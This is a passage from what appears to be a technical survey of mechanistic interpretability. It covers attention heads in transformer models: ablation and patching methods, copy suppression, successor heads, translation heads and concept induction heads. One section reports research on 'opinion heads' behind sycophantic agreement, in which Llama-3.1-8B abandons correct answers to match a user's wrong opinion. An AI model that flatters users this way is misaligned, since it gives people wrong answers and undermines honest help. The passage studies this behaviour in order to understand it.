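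Path patching can test a single route between heads. For example, one can change only what an induction head's keys receive from the previous-token head, so that everything else still receives the original output. If the induction head then attends to the wrong place, its attention depends on that K-composition route.

Zero and mean ablation can give very different results, as they did for the first MLP in Fittschen and colleagues' model, where the induction head needed only that MLP's average output. The term "mean ablation" also covers more than one operation. Bajaj and colleagues set a head's attention scores to their mean, which makes the head attend evenly to all positions. This tests whether the head's attention pattern matters, but the head's output still varies with the text.

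Olsson and colleagues also use a variant they call pattern-preserving ablation. They save every attention pattern from one run of the model, then run it again with one head's output set to zero and all attention patterns fixed to the saved ones. Later heads still attend to the same positions, but the information they move no longer includes the removed head's contribution. A previous-token head can therefore seem unimportant in this test even if induction depends on it, because it mainly contributes to later attention patterns. A full ablation, which lets the patterns change, would reveal that dependence.

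#### Controls and backup heads

Removing heads can also improve the behaviour under study. Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured the probability of the word that had followed it the first time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this probability was 0.0042 with the top induction head removed and 0.0002 with the top 100 removed. Removing 100 random heads instead raised the probability in seven of the eight models tested, which suggests that the drop was not due to general damage.

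The Llama models barely favoured the following word even before ablation, although Chen, Ying and colleagues found seven induction heads in one of them. Those heads have many chances to match in a long repeated random sequence, but may have little influence on the output after a single repeated word.

Backup heads make ablation results harder to interpret because they take over when another head is removed. They explain why removing GPT-2 Small's name movers had so little effect, and probably why removing L4H11 alone did too. Olsson and colleagues point out that the final normalisation can also hide a head's importance. If two heads have the same effect and one is removed, the normalisation's divisor may shrink, which enlarges the other head's contribution.

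Patching and path patching have the same problem whenever later heads can change in response. Freezing the later attention patterns prevents a backup head from attending to different positions, but the result describes a model that can't adjust as the real one would. Ablating heads in groups is more informative if random groups from the same layers serve as a control.

### Opinion heads

Chen, Ying and colleagues used activation patching to study sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and kept those where the sentence changed a correct answer to the wrong one. They then replaced parts of the run with the opinion by the same parts of the run without it, and measured

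$$\bar\Delta = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}} ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's. If $\Delta$ is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference.

The ten early heads with the largest effects, called opinion heads, were all in layers 0 to 16, before the answer becomes readable in the residual stream. Patching the best four reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. A control swapped the letters of two answers, changing the correct letter, without stating any opinion. Early heads' effects in this control correlated only weakly (0.26) with their effects when an opinion was stated, so the opinion heads don't seem to be general answer-finding heads.

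These ten heads do not appear to be induction heads, since none passes both of the tests described above and all score about zero on copying. They could easily have been, because the prompt ends with the start of the model's answer, "I believe the answer is (", which repeats the user's words up to the letter. An induction head would copy the letter that came next in the user's text.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because only seven heads in the whole model pass both tests, and ten heads chosen at random would almost certainly fail too. The copying score also measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it misses any effect an early head has through later layers.

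Two further experiments provide better evidence. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element", eight of the ten strongest heads were the same as before, which literal copying can't explain. Chen, Ying and colleagues also patched heads' outputs from one question into an unrelated one. The opinion heads' outputs raised the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as those of the later, answer-retrieving heads. The researchers conclude that an opinion head mainly writes a reference to the user's choice, which later heads resolve using the rest of the prompt.

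They also compared patching with zero ablation. Zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt contained a wrong opinion, but lowered it by up to 6 points when the prompt contained no opinion. Patching would not reveal that drop in accuracy, because it changes only the part of the head's output that differs between the two prompts.

### Testing a whole explanation

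While the interventions so far each test a component or a route, causal scrubbing tests a complete explanation. It is the method used in the 2022 experiments on a two-layer model described earlier. The researcher states which information each component needs, then replaces everything else with activations from other texts that share that information. If the induction head's queries depend only on the current token, computing them on any text with the same token at that position should not raise the loss.

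By this test, the simple induction account recovered only 35% of the loss, and its most refined version recovered 86%. Even a high percentage needs some care, because a replacement's improvements on some tokens can offset its harm on others in the average loss.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a less demanding test in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He also used two-layer attention-only models, but replaced only the heads' attention scores with idealised versions. Making the previous-token head attend exactly one position back recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by ablating it. Making the induction head attend only to exact one-token matches and the first token recovered about 65%, and adding two-token matches recovered another 10%.

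These percentages are higher than the 35% from causal scrubbing partly because Scherlis left the heads' values unchanged. His results support the account of where the heads attend, while scrubbing also restricted what information they could move. Both experiments suggest that the description of the previous-token head is nearly complete and that most of what the simple account omits concerns how the induction head finds matches.

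### Interventions during training

Interventions on a finished model can't explain how the circuit formed. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* therefore clamps activations throughout training, forcing part of the circuit to act as if already learned while the rest learns normally. This separates attention to the previous token, matching, and copying, which otherwise develop together. The experiments trace the sudden appearance of induction heads to the interaction of these parts. They used small models and synthetic data, so the timing may differ in a language model.

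Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, changed the training data instead. For each training text $z$, they estimated how much a head's score $f$ would change if $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f .$$

$\nabla L(z)$ and $\nabla f$ are the gradients of the loss on $z$ and of the score. They show how the loss and the score respond to small changes in the weights. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The calculation covers only the head's own weights.

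They then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters over the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads form later, and repeating those texts made them form earlier. Removing or repeating the same number of random texts had no such effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless repeated strings. Synthetic texts with similar patterns raised the 14-million-parameter model's induction score from 0.432 to 0.485 by the end of the test period.

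The influential texts mainly affected how fast the heads formed. Scores with and without these texts eventually reached similar levels, and the heads still developed when 95% of the texts in a window of training were masked, so no small set of texts was essential.

The main measure was the prefix-matching score, so these results show when heads began to attend to the right tokens. A test of the heads' output is needed to show that they also began to copy those tokens. Because the calculation was restricted to one head's weights, it also leaves out texts that help an induction head indirectly by improving the previous-token head it depends on.

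### A theory of sudden formation

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) derive mathematically why a previous-token head might appear suddenly. They call it a copy head because it copies information from one position to the next, but it is the first head of the induction circuit, not the induction head itself.

Their model has one layer with one head, and learns to output the previous token at every position. They use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from random weights and finds the attention pattern that is most probable given $P$ training sequences. For sequences of length $L$, they write the pattern as a mixture of two:

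$$G = c_1\,\frac{J}{L} + c_G\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{L}} .$$

$J$ is a matrix of ones, which attends evenly to every position, and $S$ attends only to the previous position. With softmax attention each row must sum to 1, so a larger $c_G$ means a smaller $c_1$. The random starting weights favour even attention, while the training data favour attention to the previous token. As $P$ grows, both patterns are locally stable at first, and then the more probable one switches abruptly from even attention to previous-token attention. The data required for this switch grows roughly as $L\,(\ln L)^2$.

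With linear attention, which uses the scores directly as weights instead of applying softmax, the model first learns to attend evenly and then shifts gradually to the previous token. Trained models matched both predictions. With softmax, the loss dropped sharply at about 300 training sequences, close to the calculated value.

The derivation relies on strong assumptions:

- The tokens are random, and every token is equally likely.
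- The model is trained directly on the previous-token task, whereas a language model develops the head while learning to predict the next token.
- There is no ban on attending to later positions, and the sequence forms a ring, so the first position copies from the last.
- The residual stream is infinitely wide, and the sequences are long.

The theory also compares models trained on different amounts of data. A jump between such models doesn't have to appear as a jump during one training run, but previous-token heads form suddenly in language models, which makes a connection between the two kinds of jump plausible.

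Lavie and colleagues conclude that softmax attention gives no warning before the transition. The evidence from language models is mixed. Li found that the weights of future previous-token heads in two Pythia models began to stand out only as the behaviour appeared. Xu tracked how many independent directions a head's output covers across different texts. In Pythia 1B, this number was already elevated by the time a previous-token head and an induction head formed.

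## Heads that suppress, shift or translate the attended token

A head that fails every copying test can still lower the attended token's logit, or raise the logit of the next item in a sequence or of a related word, such as a capital city or a translation. Each of these effects produces a recognisable pattern in the expanded OV matrix, although not always on the diagonal.

Most of the studies below use a corrected version of that matrix,

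$$M = W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $\text{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP, applied to each token's embedding separately. The name-mover test made the same correction. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, give a good reason for it in GPT-2 Small. When they deleted the original embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. Later layers therefore seem to get a token's identity from the MLP's output.

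### Suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied one head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7. Their opening example is the text "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier components raise the logit of "love", which is already in the text.
2. L10H7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. Its OV matrix lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The third step predicts a strongly negative diagonal. For 84.7% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, so attending to a token lowers its logit more than almost any other token's. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of" and "their". The weights also predict the head's behaviour on real text. In 78% of cases where L10H7 gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

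The second step requires an unusual QK matrix. An induction head compares the current token with stored predecessors, whereas L10H7 compares the token the model is about to predict with the tokens in the text. The table to check is therefore

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

whose rows are predicted tokens and whose columns are source tokens. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.7% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that simply matched the current token with earlier copies might give a similar result. McDougall and colleagues replaced the predicted token with the current one in this calculation, and the diagonal stood out much less.

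#### How much of the head this explains

To measure how much of L10H7 the account covers, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from sources among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the source token's own logit. They then measured the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the altered and normal predictions, and compared it with the divergence after replacing the head's whole direct effect with an average:

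$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{suppression kept}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{all averaged}}} = 76.9\% .$$

This is impressive for a single mechanism on ordinary web text, but the number overstates how well the mechanism explains the head. Ablations of the same kind also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so heads that aren't suppressors can score fairly well too. The altered head also uses its real attention weights for the sources it keeps, so the test doesn't check how the head computes those weights. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the predicted token's unembedding direction, they recovered 25% of the effect. They recovered 61% after counting related words as matches and fitting a scale and an offset for every token. What makes L10H7 attend is therefore only partly understood, although it is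 well established what the head writes.

The suppression is also less specific to the source token than the diagonal suggests. In 42% of cases, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

#### Negative name movers and self-repair

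In the name task, Wang and colleagues had already found that L10H7 and L11H10 lower the correct answer's logit, and called them negative name movers. L10H7 is also called an "anti-induction" head because, on repeated random tokens, it attends where an induction head would but lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Copy suppression explains why the head lowers the right answer in both cases. When other heads predict a token that already appears in the text, L10H7 lowers that token's logit, whether or not the prediction is correct. On ordinary text, this makes the model's prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, but it helps on average.

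This also explains some of the self-repair that makes ablation results hard to interpret. Suppose the name movers add 4 to Mary's logit and the negative heads then subtract 1.5. If someone removes the name movers, the negative heads have less to suppress, so Mary's logit falls by 2.5 instead of 4. McDougall and colleagues measured each later head's contribution to the gap between the two names' logits, before and after ablating the name movers. The two negative heads supplied 39% of the total compensation.

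Backup heads supply another part. They copy names, but attend to a name less when a name mover is already writing it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that one such head, L10H6, adds 0.07 to the gap in the intact model and 0.21 once the primary name movers are removed. A random comparison head stays near 0.01.

The signal between the heads is not fully known in either case. The unembedding direction of the predicted name, the obvious candidate, mattered slightly less for L10H7's attention than the rest of the name movers' output, and removing that direction barely changed most backup heads.

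#### Why a model would learn to suppress

McDougall and colleagues offer three explanations for copy suppression, which they call speculative. Suppression may reduce overconfidence, since L10H7 makes GPT-2 less overconfident while most heads make it more so. It may correct crude copying by heads that formed earlier. Or it may offset each token's tendency to predict itself, a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The third can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models use separate matrices and still show copy suppression, though it is weaker.

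*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives evidence that Pythia models prefer a repeated name before they learn to suppress it. Early in training, they get the name task wrong more often than chance because they prefer the name that appears twice. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly on only 32% of prompts. At that point, the head that later suppresses the repeated name gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second mention. A thousand steps later, it gave 85%. Putting only this head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' preferences. The same operation closed 68% of the gap in the 410-million-parameter model and 41% in the 1-billion-parameter model.

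So copying came first and suppression corrected it, which fits the second explanation. The match isn't exact, because these heads attend to a repeated name and lower the wrong name's logit, while GPT-2's negative name movers attend to the predicted name and lower the right name's logit. Dahiya and Blondin don't establish why copying develops first.

A small model trained to sort lists fits the first explanation better. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), ablating the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, as expected if the head only adjusts confidence. This head works in parallel with the copying head, so it can't be responding to the copying head's output. A negative diagonal alone therefore doesn't show that a head uses the same mechanism as L10H7.

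### Shifting

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that raise the logit of the next item in a sequence. Attending to "Monday" raises the logit of "Tuesday", and attending to "7" raises the logit of "8". In the expanded OV matrix, the large entries are one step off the diagonal.

Their test uses eight lists: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, "first" to "tenth", days, months, the abbreviations of both, and the letters of the alphabet. If $s(a)$ is the successor of token $a$ in list $S$, a head passes for $a$ when

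$$M_{s(a),a} > M_{b,a} \quad \text{for every other } b \text{ in } S .$$

A head counts as a successor head if it maps more than half of the tested tokens to their successors, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head, L12H0, scored eight times as high as the next one.

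This test is easier than the ranking test for copying, because "Tuesday" has to score higher than the other six days but not the remaining 50,000 tokens. Numbers also make up 200 of the 294 items, before spelling variants, so a head could qualify by handling numbers alone. Scores for the separate lists are more informative, and Gould and colleagues plot them for the best heads in three models.

The eigenvalue score doesn't help identify shifts. It is zero for a perfect shift of the days of the week, as it was for the ring of three tokens. A perfect shift of the alphabet doesn't wrap around from Z to A, so all its eigenvalues are zero and the score is undefined.

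#### Shared number features

One matrix may be able to handle numbers, months and ordinals because "February", "second" and "2" share a direction meaning "number two", so the head needs to learn the step from two to three only once. Gould and colleagues looked for such directions in the output of Pythia-1.4B's first MLP, using a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few features. They found ten features, one for each final digit. The feature for 2, for example, is active on "2", "32" and "172".

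Two further experiments suggest that the features are more than a by-product of the autoencoder. In the first, a linear classifier trained to read the last digit from number tokens gave the right position for 94 of 102 items of other kinds, such as months and Roman numerals. In the second, subtracting the 5 feature from the representation of "fifth" and adding the 7 feature made "eighth" the head's top choice among the ordinals. Edits that raised the digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

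Edits to a lower digit mostly failed. Successor heads favour items after the correct answer over items before it, and the ten features don't contain this bias, so the head must also use other information. The edits didn't work at all for days or letters, so the shared features don't explain the best-known example of what these heads do, which is mapping "Monday" to "Tuesday".

#### Successor heads in use

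In a random sample of ordinary text, succession accounted for about 38% of the reduction in loss from L12H0. The head also helped complete acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". The name "successor head" therefore describes a test the head passes and its most common use, but not everything it does. There is strong evidence that the model uses L12H0 for numbered lists. On all 64 prompts that Gould and colleagues collected, removing its direct effect lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's did.

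Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used attention instead of weights to look for successor heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. Given four or five items of a sequence, a successor head should attend to the latest one, so Xu removed the five heads in each model that best fit this pattern.

| Model | Loss of accuracy, chosen heads | Random heads from the same layers |
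|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 points | 21 ± 30 points |
| OLMo 1B | 81 points | 58 ± 18 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 points | 21 ± 32 points |

The chosen heads are hard to tell apart from random ones, partly because many are in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads lowered performance by 58 points. Pythia's top candidate puts 91% of its attention on the item before the latest one. Attention is a poor way to find successor heads because a head that copies the latest item would have the same attention pattern. But Xu selected heads without using the OV matrices, so these results are not evidence that the models lack heads that pass Gould and colleagues' test.

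### Relations read from weights

A head might also implement relations between tokens other than succession. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva tested heads for 20 relations, using the top-$k$ score described earlier. They set $k$ to 10 for most relations, or 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary, and used a stricter $k$ of 1 or 3 for copying. They counted a head as implementing a relation if it succeeded on at least 15% of the pairs.

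Random matrices rarely reach that threshold. Elhelo and Geva drew matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's real ones. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of its 1,200 trained heads. In the other five models, none did. To find suppressing heads, they reversed the sign and took the top $k$ again. The table gives the number of heads that raise the related token, then the number that suppress it.

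| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any word to itself | 35 / 8 | 9 / 7 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 2 |
| name to itself | 71 / 23 | 23 / 7 | 3 / 3 | 14 / 8 |
| country to capital | 60 / 19 | 31 / 5 | 5 / 1 | 26 / 10 |
| year to next year | 47 / 5 | 22 / 0 | – | – |
| English to Spanish | – | – | 3 / 2 | 10 / 7 |

Suppression evidently occurs in models other than GPT-2 Small. Across the models, 20% to 36% of the heads that passed the test for any relation passed for at least one suppressing relation. Many heads also passed for several relations.

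The method recovered all three name movers and both negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, and 21 more heads that copy names. A head with a high score from its weights may not visibly copy names in a given text. For example, L8H11, one of the 21 additional heads, has a score of 0.88, but it put the name among its top outputs only 23% of the time when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name. This rose to 92% on a prompt of repeated names such as "John->John". The OV matrix is the same in both cases, and only the attention differs.

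#### Do the models need these heads?

To check this, Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position of a prompt such as "The capital of France is", and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
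| Pythia 12B, capitals | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| Pythia 12B, next year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, capitals | 19 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, English to Spanish | 54 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, English to Spanish | 175 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The result for capitals is convincing. Removing the 75 heads from Pythia 12B eliminated the ability completely and left accuracy on two control tasks unchanged. However, this required removing many heads, including many below the 15% threshold, so no single head stores the capitals. By contrast, translation into Spanish hardly depends on the heads that appear to translate.

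A list of pairs can be used to find only the relations that someone thought to include, so Elhelo and Geva also searched without one. They took the tokens whose embeddings each head enlarges most and asked GPT-4o to describe what the head maps them to. One head in Pythia 6.9B, L16H11, maps week to month, month to year and year to decade. Human graders agreed with GPT-4o about whether a head had a pattern in 80% of cases. Most errors were patterns that GPT-4o had made up, so its descriptions need checking.

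### Translation

The Spanish result may partly reflect weak candidate heads. The best head in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on about ten of 34 word pairs (29%), and no head reached the threshold for French. But there is also a structural reason to doubt that large models translate with a table of word pairs in an OV matrix. The same matrix applies whatever language the user asks for. Attending to "Monday" can raise the logits of both "lunes" and "lundi", but it can't favor the requested language unless earlier layers have already written that language into the position of "Monday".

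More recent work on running models suggests that the heads important for translation don't work by looking up words. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) compared 56 translation directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B and found that largely the same heads matter in all of them, with Hebrew and Hindi differing most. Ablating ten of these heads also weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences in all eight target languages, which would be unexpected if the heads only looked up words.

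*Translation Heads* (2026) also found that only a few heads were consistently important across twenty translation directions. Adding those heads' average outputs to a model's activations made it translate without instructions or examples. An average over many texts contains no particular word to translate, so these outputs must encode the task itself. This fits with *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), which sorted the important heads by what they attend to. Some attend to the words being translated, but others attend to cues such as the word "English" or a colon.

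In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) identified heads that come closer to translating what they attend to. These "retrieval-transition heads" find a fact in a text in one language and help to produce it in another. Across four multilingual benchmarks, disabling them harmed Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B more than disabling ordinary retrieval heads did. They selected the heads by behaviour, which doesn't show whether the OV matrix itself changes the language or passes on a meaning that later layers turn into words. In the second case, the heads would be copying meaning rather than tokens.

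### "Monday" under four matrices

Suppose the vocabulary consists of the seven English and seven Spanish names for the days of the week, all with equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.07. A head puts all its attention on "Monday". In each idealised matrix below, every source token changes at most one logit, and changes it by 4.

| Output matrix | Diagonal entry for "Monday" | Logit changed | Top-ranked output | Probability of "Monday" afterwards | Eigenvalue score |
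|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copying | 4 | "Monday" +4 | "Monday" | 0.81 | 1 |
| suppressing | −4 | "Monday" −4 | the other 13, tied | 0.001 | −1 |
| successor | 0 | "Tuesday" +4 | "Tuesday" | 0.015 | 0 |
| English to Spanish | 0 | "lunes" +4 | "lunes" | 0.015 | undefined |

The attention pattern is the same in all four rows. The sign of the diagonal distinguishes copying from suppression, but the successor and the translator both have zeros there. Specific pairs, such as ("Monday", "Tuesday") and ("Monday", "lunes"), distinguish those two. The suppressor can be identified only from the bottom of the output ranking, because the top-ranked output gives no information.

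The matrices also don't show when each head would attend to "Monday". A head like L10H7 attends to it mainly when the model is already predicting "Monday", which is when suppression matters most. If an earlier copying head has raised the probability of "Monday" from 0.07 to 0.81, subtracting 4 from its logit brings the probability back down to 0.07. Without that earlier increase, the same subtraction only lowers the probability from 0.07 to 0.001.

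## Copying a word's meaning rather than its tokens

Copying tokens can't explain translation. "Niño" in Spanish and "孩子" in Chinese both mean "child", but they share no tokens, so a head that only raises the logit of the token it attends to can't turn one into the other. Even within a language, a tokenizer can split a word into pieces that mean little separately, such as "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". An ordinary induction head copies "card" and then "inals", and neither step depends on whether the text is about birds or clergy.

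Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* a second kind of head, which copies the meaning of the whole word. They call heads of this kind concept induction heads and the ordinary ones token induction heads. The title comes from a theory in psychology that readers recognise familiar words whole but have to sound out unfamiliar ones.

### Two scores from patching

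The researchers looked for both kinds of head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, using activation patching. Take the text "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", which should continue with "cardinals". A second text also ends in "I hear the" but doesn't contain the word. The researchers replaced one head's output at the end of the second text with its output at the end of the first, and measured two things:

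- **Token copying score:** how much the patch raises the probability of the next token to be copied. This score uses random tokens, so meaning can't help.
- **Concept copying score:** how much the patch raises the probability of a word's second token, one position later. This score uses real words of several tokens. In the example, the second text now continues with "card", and the score is the rise in the probability of "inals".

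Either kind of head could raise the probability of "card", so we distinguish them by the second token, "inals". The second text has no earlier "cardinals" in which a head could match "card" and find "inals", so the extra probability of "inals" has to come from the patched output, which the head computed before "card" appeared. Copying only the next token doesn't require that output to include "inals".

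A head could also pass this test by copying a list of upcoming tokens, regardless of their meaning. The researchers therefore measured the same effect for the second of several random tokens and found it was weaker.

Single heads have tiny effects. L14H1 has the highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b, about ten times that of the next head, but it raises the second token's probability by only 0.0011. The scores are therefore mainly useful for ranking heads, and the later experiments change dozens of heads at once. Across all heads, the two scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b.

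### Where the heads look

Token heads tend to attend to the token that came next the first time the sequence appeared, which is what the prefix-matching score measures. Concept heads tend to attend to the last token of the upcoming word, here "inals". Feucht and colleagues call this last-token matching. It makes sense because "inals" is the first position where the model has access to the whole word. Earlier research found that the early layers assemble a word's meaning there.

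Heads that attend more to these positions tend to have higher patching scores, and the correlation is about as strong for concept heads as for token heads. The correlation is noisy in both cases, so a head's attention pattern only roughly indicates what it copies.

The simple previous-token step can't make a head attend to the last token of a multi-token word. In "the cardinals", it stores "the" at the position of "card", but the last token, "inals", is one position later. A concept head must match on either information carried forward more than one position or information about the word as a whole, and we can't tell which from its attention pattern.

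### Removing each kind of head

To test what the heads do, the researchers gave each model a numbered list of ten French words with English translations of the first nine, and had it translate the tenth. In other versions, the model had to give synonyms, antonyms, or exact copies of either English words or nonsense made from random tokens. The researchers then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages over 1,024 documents. The table shows the pattern in Llama-2-7b.

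| Task | Token heads ablated | Concept heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| copying nonsense | accuracy collapses | largely intact |
| translation, synonyms, antonyms | much smaller losses | accuracy falls quickly |
| copying English words | little change | little change |

This is a double dissociation, in which each ablation harms a task that the other spares. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, presumably because either kind of head can do it.

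The separation is less clean in the other models. Ablating concept heads in OLMo-2-7b also reduced nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest the two functions may still be partly fused in that model because it trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

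Ablating Llama-2-7b's concept heads did less damage to translation when the French words were single tokens, so token heads may also help to translate such words. The separation between the two kinds of head was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

Ablating the top 32 token heads also changed how the models continued a repeated passage. The intact models copied a sentence by Nabokov exactly, but after ablation Llama-2-7b paraphrased it, turning "in many cases have caught myself" into "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8b replaced a Python loop with a one-line expression that does the same thing. This is good evidence that models can reproduce a passage's meaning when they can't copy its exact tokens, although the paraphrases were not always accurate. No other model's rewritten code was equivalent to the original, and Pythia's version of the Nabokov sentence made a different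 claim. Pythia stayed much closer to the text when only 16 heads were ablated and it had a longer start to copy from.

### The same word in another language

If concept heads copy meaning, their output for "niño" should also work in a prompt that involves no Spanish. The researchers tested this with two prompts, each containing five example translations and a new word. One prompt asked Llama-2-7b to translate "niño" from Spanish to Italian, and the other asked it to translate a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Patching the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second made the model write "孩子", the Chinese translation of "niño", instead of translating the Japanese word.

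The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8% of the model's heads. *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* (Feucht, 2026) reports a success rate of almost 40%, close to the model's usual accuracy when translating Japanese to Chinese. The grading was fairly lenient. It accepted any listed synonym and any answer that contained the right word or was contained in it, so "子" alone would count if it was part of the right word. Even so, copying Spanish or Italian tokens would not produce Chinese. The method also worked in Llama-3-8b and with other sets of languages. Other heads, which carry information about the task, affect which language the model writes in.

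*Translation Heads* reports a similar division for whole sentences. It ranks heads separately by how much they matter for using the right language and for preserving the meaning. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads in the two rankings are mostly different. Their Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) is 0.13, which means that about 23% of the heads in each set are also in the other, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

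The parallel with concept heads is loose, because the average outputs used in the sentence experiments don't carry the meaning of any particular sentence.

### Concept and token lenses

The patching experiments show what concept heads write on particular prompts. Their weights can also be used to read a word's meaning from any vector in the residual stream. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, add up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

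$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{h \in C} W_{OV}^h .$$

Multiplying a residual stream vector by this matrix, called the concept lens, gives roughly what the heads would write if they all attended only to that vector's position. The result is approximate because the heads are in different layers, and each layer reads a different vector when the model runs. Summing the matrices of the top 80 token heads instead gives the token lens.

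Multiplying the concept lens's output by the unembedding turns it into words. For "inals", the lens gives words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The expanded OV matrix can't distinguish these meanings, because it starts from the same embedding of "inals" in every prompt.

#### Testing the lenses with analogies

The researchers then tested the lenses on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. This kind of arithmetic became well known in 2013 with word2vec, a method for representing words as vectors. They put each word after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and took the residual stream vector at its last token. If $a$, $b$ and $b'$ are the vectors for Athens, Greece and China, they computed

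$$La - Lb + Lb' = L(a - b + b')$$

and checked whether the transformed vector for Beijing was the nearest among all the words in the task.

The lens changes which words count as close by enlarging some directions and shrinking others, but the equation shows that it doesn't change the arithmetic. Suppose each word's vector has three numbers, which represent whether it is a capital, which country it belongs to, and how it is spelled. Let Athens be (1, 0, 5), Greece (0, 0, 1), China (0, 1, 2) and Beijing (1, 1, 0). Then Athens − Greece + China is (1, 1, 6), which is 6 away from Beijing but only 1.4 away from Athens. A lens that removes the spelling number makes Beijing an exact match.

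| Analogies | Untransformed vectors | Concept lens | Token lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| countries and capitals | 47% | 80% | lower than concept lens |
| "code" and "coding" | about 30% | lower than token lens | about 80% |

On capitals, the concept lens did as well as the model does when it answers directly after seeing five examples, and better than a lens made from all the model's heads. The token lens is a useful control because it combines the same number of heads but emphasises different information. Both lenses could produce plural nouns, but only the token lens could turn the verb "search" into "searches". This fits the proposed division, since the ending on a noun changes its meaning, while the ending on a verb mostly marks grammatical agreement.

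A lens made from all the heads did at least as well on three of the 14 word2vec tasks, including comparatives such as "bigger". Some other relations can't work as analogies. For opposites, the method would need "possible" − "impossible" to equal "impossible" − "possible", which can only happen if the two words have the same vector. Where the method failed on verb forms, the nearest word was often one of the three words in the question, as with Athens in the toy example.

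One head's OV matrix has a rank of at most 128 in this model, but the sum of 80 such matrices has full rank, 4,096, so it doesn't completely remove any direction. The lenses therefore don't isolate a strict subspace, despite the paper's title. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions gave about the same accuracy, though not better, so most of the information used to solve the analogies is in a small part of the space. However, the results come from one model and don't establish a clean boundary between meaning and spelling.

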